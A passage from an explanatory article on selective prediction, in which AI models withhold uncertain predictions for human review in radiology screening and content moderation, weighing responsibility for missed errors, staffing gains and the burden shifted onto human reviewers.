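Radiologists don't see the films that the selector accepts, so they can't explain why a tumor was missed. The toolmaker may not accept responsibility either. ScreenPoint describes its product as an aid for physicians and warns that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use, so a clinic that used it to clear exams unread would exceed its approved purpose. ChestLink, by contrast, is intended for autonomous reporting. Elías-Cabot's team calls for research on the legal and safety questions before clinics stop reading low-risk exams.

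A hospital that fixes its false-positive rate knows beforehand roughly how many errors it will let through, which makes it harder to avoid deciding who is responsible for them. Someone with the authority to stop the system should approve that number and answer for it. If the hospital adds the threshold to its audit records, it can later tell an expected error from a fault.

### Does withholding help people or burden them?

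The case for withholding some predictions is strongest where people cannot read everything. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. A hospital that can read only half of its films promptly should compare the selector with leaving the other half in a queue, where an undiagnosed cancer can grow. The mammography studies also suggest that the cases a selector treats as easy are in fact easy, since radiologists found very few cancers among the exams that the German tool classified as normal.

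The argument against selective prediction is that the model keeps the quick, routine decisions and leaves people with the slow, disputed ones. A selector can also withhold an important class too often. In *SCRIB* (2022), Lin, Glass and colleagues give the example of a stage of light sleep that doctors particularly want to identify. A model can also withhold correct labels and release wrong ones, so that reviewers spend their time confirming the correct labels and don't see the errors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found that models which classify clinical conditions were often unsure of correct labels and confident in wrong ones, especially on rarer conditions.

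Withholding moves the harder work onto people, so an employer should not expect them to handle as many cases per hour as before. It doesn't have to move errors onto them too. The evidence for withholding is stronger for low-risk mammograms, where a human reader adds little, than for chest X-rays, where tools clear only about a fifth of films or less at high sensitivity. In content moderation, the case for withholding depends largely on how serious the company considers an error.

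Operators can also reduce the number of withheld cases over time. Bachar and colleagues propose sending posts with unclear evidence to senior reviewers, and rewriting a rule when a post shows that the rule is unclear. A clearer rule could settle many later cases that reviewers would otherwise have to decide one at a time.
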